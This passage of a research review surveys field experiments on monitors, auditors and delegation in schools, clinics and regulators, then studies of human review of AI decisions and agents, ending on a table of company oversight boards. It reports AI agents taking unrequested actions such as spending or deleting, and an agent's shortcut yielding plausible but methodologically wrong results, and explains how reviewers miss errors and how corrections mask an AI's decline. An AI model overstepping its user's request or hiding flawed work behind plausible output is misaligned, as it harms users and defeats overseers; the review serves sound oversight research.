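The best recent evidence on autonomy concerns a reform in Chicago. In 2016, the city's school district began to give selected school heads more control over budgets, the curriculum and daily operations, and to supervise them less. The reform therefore moved authority from the overseer, the district, to its agents, the heads.

In *When Decentralization Works*, Jackson (2025) compared 68 elementary schools with similar schools before and after the reform. The share of pupils who passed maths and English tests rose by 3 to 4 percentage points relative to the comparison schools, or about 0.1 standard deviations. After three years the gains had grown to 5.6 points in maths and more than 7 in English. The reform cost less than $50 per pupil. Heads used their freedom to reduce class sizes by about 1.2 pupils without a bigger staff budget. Jackson estimates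 that the smaller classes explain a quarter of the improvement.

Effects varied widely between schools, and Jackson estimates that the true effect was negative in about a quarter of them. Heads with a strong record or good ratings from their teachers achieved larger gains, while results got worse under less capable heads. Schools with unusual populations, such as a high share of bilingual pupils, also benefited more, perhaps because the district's standard approach had suited them poorly. Jackson's 2026 version of the working paper contains the same findings.

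Because the district chose the heads, Jackson can't completely rule out that it picked schools that were about to improve anyway. But that would not easily explain why results fell under weak heads. The estimated effects of a similar Chicago policy from 2005 were imprecise and sometimes negative. Estimates from eight studies of such reforms range from −0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations.

These results fit Aghion and Tirole's argument for delegating to a well-informed agent who shares the principal's aims. The district could also judge the heads by annual test results. The Chicago results are therefore evidence about when closer supervision has drawbacks, but they show almost nothing about whether a committee of parents could supervise a school well.

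### Parents' status

*The effects of school-based decision-making on educational outcomes* (Carr-Hill, Rolleston and colleagues, 2015), a review for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), covered 26 impact studies of 17 reforms that moved decisions to schools in low- and middle-income countries. On average, scores rose by about 0.07 standard deviations in language and 0.08 in maths. Tests that combined subjects showed a surprisingly large gain of 0.21, which may reflect a different mix of studies. In low-income countries, test scores did not rise significantly, except in one Kenyan study.

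The reforms appeared to work less well where parents had little education and lower status than school staff. Carr-Hill and colleagues link successful participation to the "real authority or status and cultural capital" of community members. A farmer who can't read may have the same vote on a committee as the head teacher, but he will find it hard to question the accounts or contradict a teacher in a meeting. Small schools could be an exception, particularly if parents cooperated with the teachers.

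Low status may not be the cause, because poor communities also have fewer books and less experienced officials, and few of the studies compared different kinds of pupils or families. Argentina's reforms show how much local conditions can matter even without a parents' committee. King reports that after provinces took over secondary schools in the 1990s, results improved only in better-off municipalities in well-governed provinces and fell in poor municipalities in badly governed ones.

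### Agreement and conflict with the randomized trials

Both kinds of research suggest that granting formal power often changes little by itself, as in Nicaragua and Uttar Pradesh. Carr-Hill and colleagues found that committees with a say over staff can improve teachers' attendance without necessarily improving learning, which matches the results of the trials in The Gambia and Burkina Faso. The agreement about parents' education is weaker than it looks, because the Gambian estimate for literate districts didn't come from random assignment either.

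The average gains in the 3ie review are harder to reconcile with the many trials that found no effect on test scores. The difference may partly be because Carr-Hill and colleagues excluded programmes that only tried to make existing local bodies work better, such as the village meetings in Uttar Pradesh. Giving schools new powers may raise scores more than reminding committees of powers they already have. The review also included studies without random assignment, so some of the measured gains may reflect advantages the schools had before the reforms.

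The evidence conflicts most clearly on parental participation. Gunnarsson and colleagues estimate that it has a large benefit, but in randomized trials, grants in Niger and elections in Indonesia made parents more active without raising average test scores. The trials deserve more weight here, but they provide less evidence about powers that parents have held for a long time, as in El Salvador, where some parents had been hiring teachers for almost twenty years.

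## Field experiments with community monitors, inspectors and auditors

The best-known evidence that ordinary people can oversee professionals comes from clinics in Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reported large health gains after villagers received information about their clinic and met with its staff. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) tested a programme modelled on that one in many more clinics and found almost none of those gains.

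### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The original trial covered 50 health facilities and about 5,000 households. In half of the areas, local organisations gave villagers a report card that compared their clinic with others and with national standards. Villagers and staff then agreed on a plan to improve the clinic over three meetings, and the organisers came back six months later to review progress.

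After a year, staff in the programme's clinics missed less work and saw more patients, and waiting times still fell (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, 2016, *Power to the people?*). Deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in the comparison areas. The programme gave villagers no new power to punish anyone, so the trial seemed to show that information and public attention can replace a formal sanction.

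Raffler and colleagues' programme used the same main steps: report cards, separate meetings with villagers and staff, and a joint meeting that produced a written agreement. The table compares the two trials.

| | Björkman and Svensson | Raffler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | 2004 | 2014 |
| Health facilities | 50 | 187 |
| Time spent on first meetings | Two half-days | One half-day |
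| Average attendance at community meetings | 150 | 100 |
| Follow-up visits before the final survey | One | Three |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births in Uganda at the time | 117 | 59 |
| Effect on child deaths | 33% lower | None found |

Twenty months after the newer programme began, villagers monitored their clinic no more than villagers elsewhere. They also used it no more often, and their children were no healthier. These results are precise enough to rule out all but very small average gains. For example, any increase in clinic use was at most about 0.07 standard deviations.

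Care improved slightly, by 0.070 standard deviations, and patient satisfaction rose by 0.077. The clearest improvement was in the supply of medicines. Clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Staff may have ordered drugs on time more often or stolen fewer of them to sell. Without the drug measure, the overall improvement in care is no longer statistically significant.

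### Why the results differ

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira reanalysed the original data and reproduced the published results, but found that vaccination rates were already higher in the programme's areas before it started, which casts doubt on its apparent effect on vaccination. The local organisations had also worked in 64% of the programme's areas before the trial, compared with 48% of the comparison areas. After allowing for this, the effects on child deaths and children's weight became smaller and less certain. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira still conclude that staff behaved better and that more people used the clinics.

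The fall in child deaths may also have been overestimated by chance. With only 25 clinics in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so a statistically significant estimate was likely to be too high.

Raffler and colleagues tested several other explanations in a 2019 version of their paper, *The Weakness of Bottom Up Accountability*. The newer trial included smaller clinics and took place mostly in other districts, but the results for health and clinic use were just as weak in every region and when only the larger clinics were analyzed. Applying the original trial's statistical methods to the new data didn't reproduce its findings either. Raffler and colleagues couldn't rule out that the longer first meetings, or a role-playing exercise in which villagers and staff swapped places, had made a difference.

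They consider Uganda's improved health the most powerful explanation. When fewer children die, there are fewer deaths for a better clinic to prevent. The 2026 paper compares six trials of similar programmes:

| Trial | Child deaths per 1,000 births at the start | More pressure from citizens | More clinic use | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
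| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The result for Uttar Pradesh is unclear because the paper's text reports an effect on child deaths but its table reports none.

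The pattern fits the explanation, but the six trials, in five countries, differ in many other ways. Raffler and colleagues also found that their programme reduced child deaths in the areas where the most children had been dying. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because they examined many subgroups. In the 2019 version, deaths fell in a similar group of clinics even though care didn't improve and clinic use didn't increase, so it isn't clear how the programme would have saved those children.

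Even if starting conditions explain the difference in child deaths, they don't show that villagers took control. Only the original trial found that citizens put more pressure on staff. In Sierra Leone, child deaths fell without an increase in this pressure, perhaps because more people went to the clinic.

### What the villagers lacked

Fewer than 20% of households in the newer programme's villages had heard of the meetings. But a hundred people attended the average community meeting, which should have been enough to organise a complaint.

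In the comparison villages, about 73% of households thought the community would find out if a health worker didn't come to work. But it was harder to know whom to blame for poor care. A report card can show that patients wait too long, but the nurse can say, often truthfully, that the government sent too few staff or no drugs. And even if villagers knew that the nurse was at fault, they couldn't dismiss her or cut her pay.

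Local health officials, who could punish staff, attended some of the meetings. Where they did, the programme's effect on care nearly doubled, though villagers applied no more pressure. The officials chose which meetings to attend, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

Other Ugandan research cited by Raffler and colleagues supports the same interpretation. Local councillors monitored officials effectively only when they could turn to members of parliament or the media for help. Politicians performed better when their performance was published, but only in constituencies with competitive elections, where voters could plausibly remove them. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, by Buntaine and Daniels, describes a possible division of labour, since citizens experience poor service directly and public institutions can impose credible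 penalties.

Better information may still be a necessary part of such programmes. In a later trial by Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), villages that held meetings without report cards saw little improvement. *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, lists 75 clinics rather than 50 because it includes this second experiment. The newer Ugandan trial also tested parts of the programme separately, but the differences between them were too small and inconsistent to show that any one part was essential.

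### Audits and meetings on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared government audits with wider participation by villagers. The trial covered more than 600 villages in Java that were building roads with public money. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and the researchers estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. They measured missing spending as the difference between the village's official accounts and this estimate.

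Normally, government auditors checked about 4% of projects. Before construction, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly come. In those villages, roughly 20% of spending went missing, compared with 28% in the other villages. The savings more than covered the cost of the audits.

Even when project officials knew they would be audited, a fifth of the money still went missing. They may have doubted that the auditor would find the theft and punish it. Auditors can easily check receipts, but a complete set of receipts doesn't prove that all the gravel went into the road. The audits also led officials to give more jobs to relatives, so some of the corruption may have taken a different form.

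Other villages received hundreds of invitations to public meetings where officials had to account for the money. Some also received anonymous comment forms. Olken found that participation had little effect on missing spending overall. According to the working paper's abstract, it reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, which made up three-quarters of spending. Villagers who worked on the road know whether they were paid, but missing gravel is harder to notice. Someone who complains about it also faces the village head's anger alone, while everyone benefits from a better road.

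According to J-PAL, the forms reduced corruption only when schools distributed them, bypassing local officials. An anonymous complaint channel may therefore be of little use if the people it is meant to expose can control access to it.

The audits may have made participation look less useful than it was. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. If, for example, participation reduced missing spending by 6 points in the half of villages without an audit and had no effect in the other half, the average effect would be 3 points, which is hard to detect.

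Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people take less part in monitoring when a credible auditor will do it for them. They base this on a reanalysis that divides the villages into smaller groups, so a new trial would need to confirm it. If it holds, adding an auditor increases total oversight by less than the auditor contributes. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's result that several overseers may each leave the work to the others.

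### Nurses in Rajasthan

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but a charity that monitored nurses in Rajasthan depended on the government to impose penalties. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how the local health administration first enforced the monitoring system and then undermined it.

Nurses at small rural health centres in Udaipur district often missed work. In a randomly chosen group of centres, the charity Seva Mandir gave the nurses a machine that stamped the date and time on a register. A nurse had to stamp the register several times on each day she was due at the centre, which for most nurses was every Monday. The charity collected the registers and passed the results to the health administration. A nurse who was absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for those absences, and one who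 did so again could be suspended.

Banerjee and Duflo trace what followed in their book *Poor Economics* (2011):

- In February 2006, the new penalties came into force.
- By August, nurses were present about 60% of the time in the monitored centres, up from about 30% before. Attendance elsewhere hadn't changed.
- In November, attendance in the monitored centres began to fall.
- By April 2007, it was no better than in the other centres.

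The registers didn't show a matching rise in unexcused absences. Instead, nurses claimed more and more "exempt days", when they were supposedly at a meeting, in training or on other official business. The researchers found no record of meetings that could explain the increase. They think supervisors in the health administration had started to accept the excuses.

A few excuses were enough to remove the penalty, which applied only to nurses absent more than half the time. Suppose a nurse misses three of the four Mondays in a month. Her absence rate is 75%, so she loses pay. If her supervisor excuses two of those absences, only two Mondays count, and she missed one of them. Her rate falls to 50% and she keeps her full salary, even though the charity has recorded every missed day correctly and the written penalty hasn't changed.

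The monitor had reliable information and the formal power to impose a sanction, but the supervisor who could grant exemptions had the real authority. The supervisor also had to work with the nurses, whereas the patients who benefited from their attendance had little influence over him. We can't tell from the trial whether he acted out of sympathy, for convenience or in return for favours.

The same charity had much more success when it controlled the salaries itself. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied the informal schools that Seva Mandir ran in the area. Teachers photographed themselves with their pupils at the start and end of each day using cameras with tamper-proof dates, and their pay depended on the days they attended. Absence was 21%, compared with 42% in schools without the cameras. The teachers were not civil servants and had less political protection than the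 nurses, so the difference between the two programmes may not be due only to who controlled the penalty. But the result makes it unlikely that the nurses' programme failed because pay can't affect attendance.

Information can also work when it reaches an official willing to act on it. In *Data and Policy Decisions* (2020), Callen, Gulzar and colleagues studied government health inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, who reported on clinics through a smartphone app. The app roughly doubled inspections after six months, but the effect had weakened by the end of the first year, and staff attendance did not clearly improve overall. However, when the system highlighted a poorly performing clinic to senior officials, doctors' attendance there rose from about 24% to 41%. The officials already had access to the reports, so highlighting a problem seems to have made them more likely to deal with it.

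The nurses' case suggests examining the exceptions to AI oversight rules as well as the rules themselves. A law may require a test before every release but let an official waive it, or a company may allow its chief executive to reclassify a release as minor. An overseer could keep reporting accurately while the rules apply to fewer and fewer cases. Publishing the number of exemptions and the reason for each would at least make this decline visible.

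### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike the monitor in Rajasthan, the pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat mostly didn't report honestly. Certain factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year and send the results to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

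In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared auditors' reports on factory pollution with independent measurements. The auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them rather than measured badly.

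The trial covered 473 factories over two years. In about half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the auditor's position in several ways at once:

- A lottery assigned each auditor to a factory, so the factory could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory. The fee was also higher than the usual market price.
- Independent engineers measured pollution again at a random sample of factories soon after the audits.
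- In the second year, auditors could earn more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly only under the new one, so their behaviour seems to have depended more on their incentives than on their skill or character.

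Pollution also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and mostly at the dirtiest factories. These were most at risk from an honest report because the regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off. In Madhya Pradesh, honest school assessments carried no consequences and changed nothing. The Gujarat trial improved the information that reached a regulator that already had strong sanctions, so it doesn't show that honest audits would reduce pollution without such a regulator.

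We can't tell from the trial which change made auditors honest. According to collusion theory, the lottery, the central pool and the repeat measurements should each have helped, but every factory in the new system got all three. The higher fee may also have allowed auditors to do the work properly, since some had charged so little that they could hardly have covered the cost of real tests. The accuracy bonus started a year later for all auditors in the new system, so its effect can't be separated from that of a year's experience.

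The Gujarat trial tested four measures together, so a regulator who wants the same result has good reason to copy the whole package. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of factories, each of them small. The state later adopted random assignment of auditors, but the trial doesn't estimate what that does without the other changes. It doesn't estimate the effect of central funding alone either, which limits its use as evidence for funding AI auditors centrally.

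A second experiment in Gujarat shows that it may be unwise to choose which factories to inspect by lottery as well. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. The factories complied only slightly more often. Random visits found few of the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to punish.

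Inspectors did better when they used their own judgement. They visited half of the factories less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those they expected to pollute the most. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's data, so it depends on more assumptions than the trial's direct results. Still, a lottery seems more useful for deciding who audits a factory than for deciding which factories need attention. The regulator had poor information about pollution, so better measurements would have helped it choose which factories to inspect.

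### Procurement officers in Pakistan

Giving a monitor more power can make results worse if the monitor contributes to the problem. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) studied about 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought ordinary supplies such as paper and printer toner for public offices. The provincial accounts office had to approve each purchase before the supplier got paid, and its staff could ask for more documents or take a long time.

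The researchers randomly assigned purchasing officers to four groups. The first group got more freedom. Its officers could make small cash purchases without prior approval, and the accounts office had to work from a fixed list of documents instead of deciding for itself what to request. Officers in the second group could earn a bonus for getting good value. The third group had both the extra freedom and the chance of a bonus, and the fourth had neither.

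Officers with more freedom paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. Prices fell most where the accounts office had tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus for saving money had little effect on average, but it lowered prices where the accounts office approved purchases promptly. Elsewhere, the monitor's delays seem to have prevented officers from responding to it.

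The 9% is a net result, so some officers may still have stolen. Suppose a package of paper has a fair price of 100 rupees. Suppliers charge 114 if they expect to wait months for payment. Without prior approval they charge 100, but a dishonest officer adds 4 for himself. The public then pays 104 instead of 114, about 9% less, even though there is more theft. A body that counted only cases of fraud would conclude that removing the monitor's power had been a mistake.

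Aghion and Tirole's model offers a reason to give a well-informed agent more freedom, but it assumes the overseer shares the principal's interests. In Punjab, the accounts office was itself an agent of the public. Its staff were not harmed by delays and might have faced criticism for approving a bad purchase. Some may also have hoped for a bribe, although slow approval isn't proof of bribery.

The result is consistent with Olken's finding that audits reduce corruption. The Indonesian auditors checked the accounts but didn't have to approve each payment, so they couldn't delay road construction. The accounts office in Punjab could hold up every purchase. This suggests that for frequent, low-risk decisions with easily measured results, checking a sample afterwards may be better than requiring approval each time.

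This reasoning applies poorly to decisions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, such as publishing a dangerous AI model for anyone to download, where a delay may be justified. Even so, the trial is a reason to measure how long approvals take and what the delay achieves. In Punjab, the share of purchases that the accounts office approved in the last month of the financial year helped identify where its power did the most harm.

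## Experiments with people who review AI decisions

Many organisations now ask an employee to approve an AI system's decisions, much as Punjab's accounts office had to approve every purchase. A single person who is allowed to overrule an AI system is the smallest possible oversight body. For example, a loan officer who is allowed to reject a computer's recommendation has real authority only if she can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to reject it. Researchers can test both conditions in controlled experiments.

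### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are "based solely on automated processing". For a decision to fall outside this rule, European data protection authorities require human involvement that is more than a token gesture, and the UK's regulator says that a rubber-stamped decision still falls under Article 22. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, summarises the regulators' position as requiring the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

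In its Schufa judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision. *Better together* cites the judgment as one of two rulings that linked fairness to human intervention.

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Neither article sets a minimum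 share of errors a reviewer must catch, so documenting compliance will be easier than showing that the review works.

### Hiring and lending professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on this kind of review, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers, as a stand-in for a job, or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

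About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

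Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, participants discriminated against women instead.

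Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because participants knew what the generic AI did. But most of them would have earned more by following either AI than by making their own choices, so rejecting the discriminatory advice could cost them money. The experiment can't show how much this incentive mattered, because it applied to both AIs. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, although choosing between strangers on a screen is much simpler than hiring a colleague.

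### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent's work can be harder to review than a recommendation, because the agent may have taken many steps to produce it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the test but contained a "silent" defect. The instructions included a warning that the test covered only basic functions.

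Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round.

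| | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked more than the required test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, so an employer who only logged whether reviewers had run tests would have been satisfied. Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They might have checked more carefully at work, since one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes.

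Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

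The standing rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted activity they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with requiring approval for every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions still came back to them for a decision. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more.

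### Scientists who supervise AI agents

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh instead observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks.

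In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its numbers fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with another set of flies.

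Other errors can be just as hard to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, yet the program still runs and the graph looks plausible.

Reading everything an agent does is impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. One scientist in the laboratory used a quicker check for an analysis of walking flies. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier.

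Passi and Singh conclude that reviewers can intervene in time only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can direct it. They find that the builders of these agents tend to provide pause buttons and approval requests but neglect to help reviewers understand the agents or see what they are doing. The study is not a trial, so it can't show how often reviewers miss errors or whether Passi and Singh's recommendations would help. But these scientists were experts evaluating agents, and they still nearly accepted a faulty analysis. An employee who reviews an agent's work between other duties is unlikely to do better.

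### How a reviewer can legitimise a flawed system

If reviewers are unreliable, a rule that requires human review may do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Those that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it precisely, but they generally expect reviewers to understand the algorithm, be able to disagree with it and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies promise. In earlier studies, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants.

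Green also argues that the promise of human review makes officials and the public too comfortable with bad algorithms. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court recognised that a risk score called COMPAS could have errors and biases. It still allowed judges to use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it relied on them to correct those problems. Human review can also shift the blame for mistakes from the managers who chose the system to the person who reviewed the case.

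Whether a mediocre reviewer helps depends on whether the agency would have bought the algorithm without one. Suppose the agency's staff make errors in 10% of cases and the algorithm would make them in 20%. A reviewer who catches 40% of the algorithm's errors, about the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding study, reduces its error rate to 12%. The reviewer prevents eight errors per hundred cases if the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, but if it bought the algorithm only because a human would review the results, errors have risen from 10 to 12 per hundred.

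None of these experiments tested whether a promise of human review makes officials more willing to adopt a flawed system. Green's evidence that people often review algorithms badly is therefore stronger than his evidence for this effect, though the Wisconsin case shows that the effect is plausible.

Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had examined and approved the justification. Writing about the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

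### Training, uncertainty and fewer reviews

One reply to Green is to train reviewers better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The coding study offers some support, since participants fixed nearly twice as large a share of silent defects after seeing their first results. But the study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain the improvement. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but this suggests that training should teach reviewers the underlying work rather than how to use the AI.

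Some of the evidence on training is discouraging. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn over several rounds to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The World Economic Forum piece says that reviewers may lose their skill once the AI does the work they used to practise on. It recommends that they regularly work without AI, as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot.

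Another possible response is to show reviewers how uncertain the system is. None of these newer experiments tested that directly. Participants in the coding study responded well when a visible failure served as a clear warning, but the effect may not last. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that second result comes from only six people. A confidence score would also fail to flag the worst cases if the system is confident when it is wrong.

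Showing reviewers more information can make the errors they miss harder to correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's actions with 12 people. With the new display, they found errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right.

The remaining option is to review fewer cases and choose them better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people asked to oversee an AI that graded exams mostly started by regrading every exam themselves. They later proposed focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do badly or an error would matter most, such as unusual answers, very high or low scores, and students who had narrowly failed. This seems sensible, but the workshops didn't test whether it catches more errors.

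Yan's experiment shows that fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. However, the users' own rules determined which actions they reviewed, so the experiment didn't test how well careful selection by experts would work. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the related point that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewer, but its experiment didn't measure how well reviewers performed.

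### How corrections can hide a decline

Even good reviewers can create a problem if managers judge the AI by its results after correction. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If the AI is right in a share r of cases and reviewers correct a share c of its errors, the share of correct results is

r + (1 − r)c

In Azevedo's example, the AI is right about 67% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors. The final results are then 90% correct, which makes the AI look 35% more accurate than it is.

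Suppose the AI is now right only 50% of the time. If reviewers still correct 70% of its errors, 85% of the final results are correct. The AI's accuracy has fallen by 17 percentage points, but managers see a fall of only 5. Reviewers also have to correct 35 errors per hundred cases instead of 23. If the extra work tires them and they correct only half of the errors, the final accuracy drops to 75%. Managers who saw only the earlier figures might have given the AI more freedom just before this drop.

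The formula also shows how far an organisation can cut reviews. If the AI is right 55% of the time and reviewers correct 65% of the errors in the cases they review, they need to review at least 85% of cases for 80% of results to be correct. Choosing the cases well would lower this figure.

Azevedo recommends judging the AI by its results before correction. A log of corrections isn't enough, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. In the original example, the log would list 23 errors per hundred cases, but the AI made 33. Azevedo's results come from theory and simulations, and real reviewers won't correct a constant share of errors. But the basic point holds as long as reviewers fix some errors and managers don't count them.

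### Why reviewers don't overrule the system

A reviewer may fail to overrule a bad decision because she doesn't know it is bad, has no time to find out, or fears that overruling it would have bad consequences for her. These problems need different remedies, since training won't help someone who knows a decision is wrong but fears for her job.

The recent experiments mostly tested the effects of reviewers' lack of knowledge. Dissanayake and colleagues varied how visible an agent's errors were, and the study of 12 people varied how an agent's actions appeared on the screen. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, participants knew about the AI's bias, but it still influenced their choices.

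None of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had. Yan changed the number of approval requests, but people who had fewer didn't make better decisions. In the coding study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. This doesn't show that more time would have helped, because fixing a defect takes time. The best evidence about time pressure here is still observational. At the software company, for example, written comments became rarer as each reviewer's load doubled.

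Researchers have done the least testing on whether reviewers avoid overruling an AI because doing so could hurt them personally. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the hiring and lending professionals said they represented their employer's point of view, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overruling the system should not hurt a reviewer's career, as it could when a company judges reviewers by how many cases they complete. The Kenyan head teachers who paid attendance bonuses to absent teachers show that personal consequences can influence overseers even when they know the facts. An experiment could test this with AI by paying some reviewers for each case they complete and others a fixed wage, then comparing how often each group overrules advice it knows is wrong.

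## Case reports of boards, trusts and panels set up by technology companies

People who review individual AI outputs work in companies run by others. Several technology companies have also set up bodies to oversee the company itself. Each company designed its own body and decided how much power to give it, so the evidence consists of case reports.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Strongest power on paper | What tested it |
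|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board | The board itself | Dismiss the chief executive | The removal of Sam Altman, 2023 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The non-profit's board | Halt the release of a model | The training pause and shelved release of 2026 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees themselves | Elect and remove most of the company's directors | No public dispute so far |
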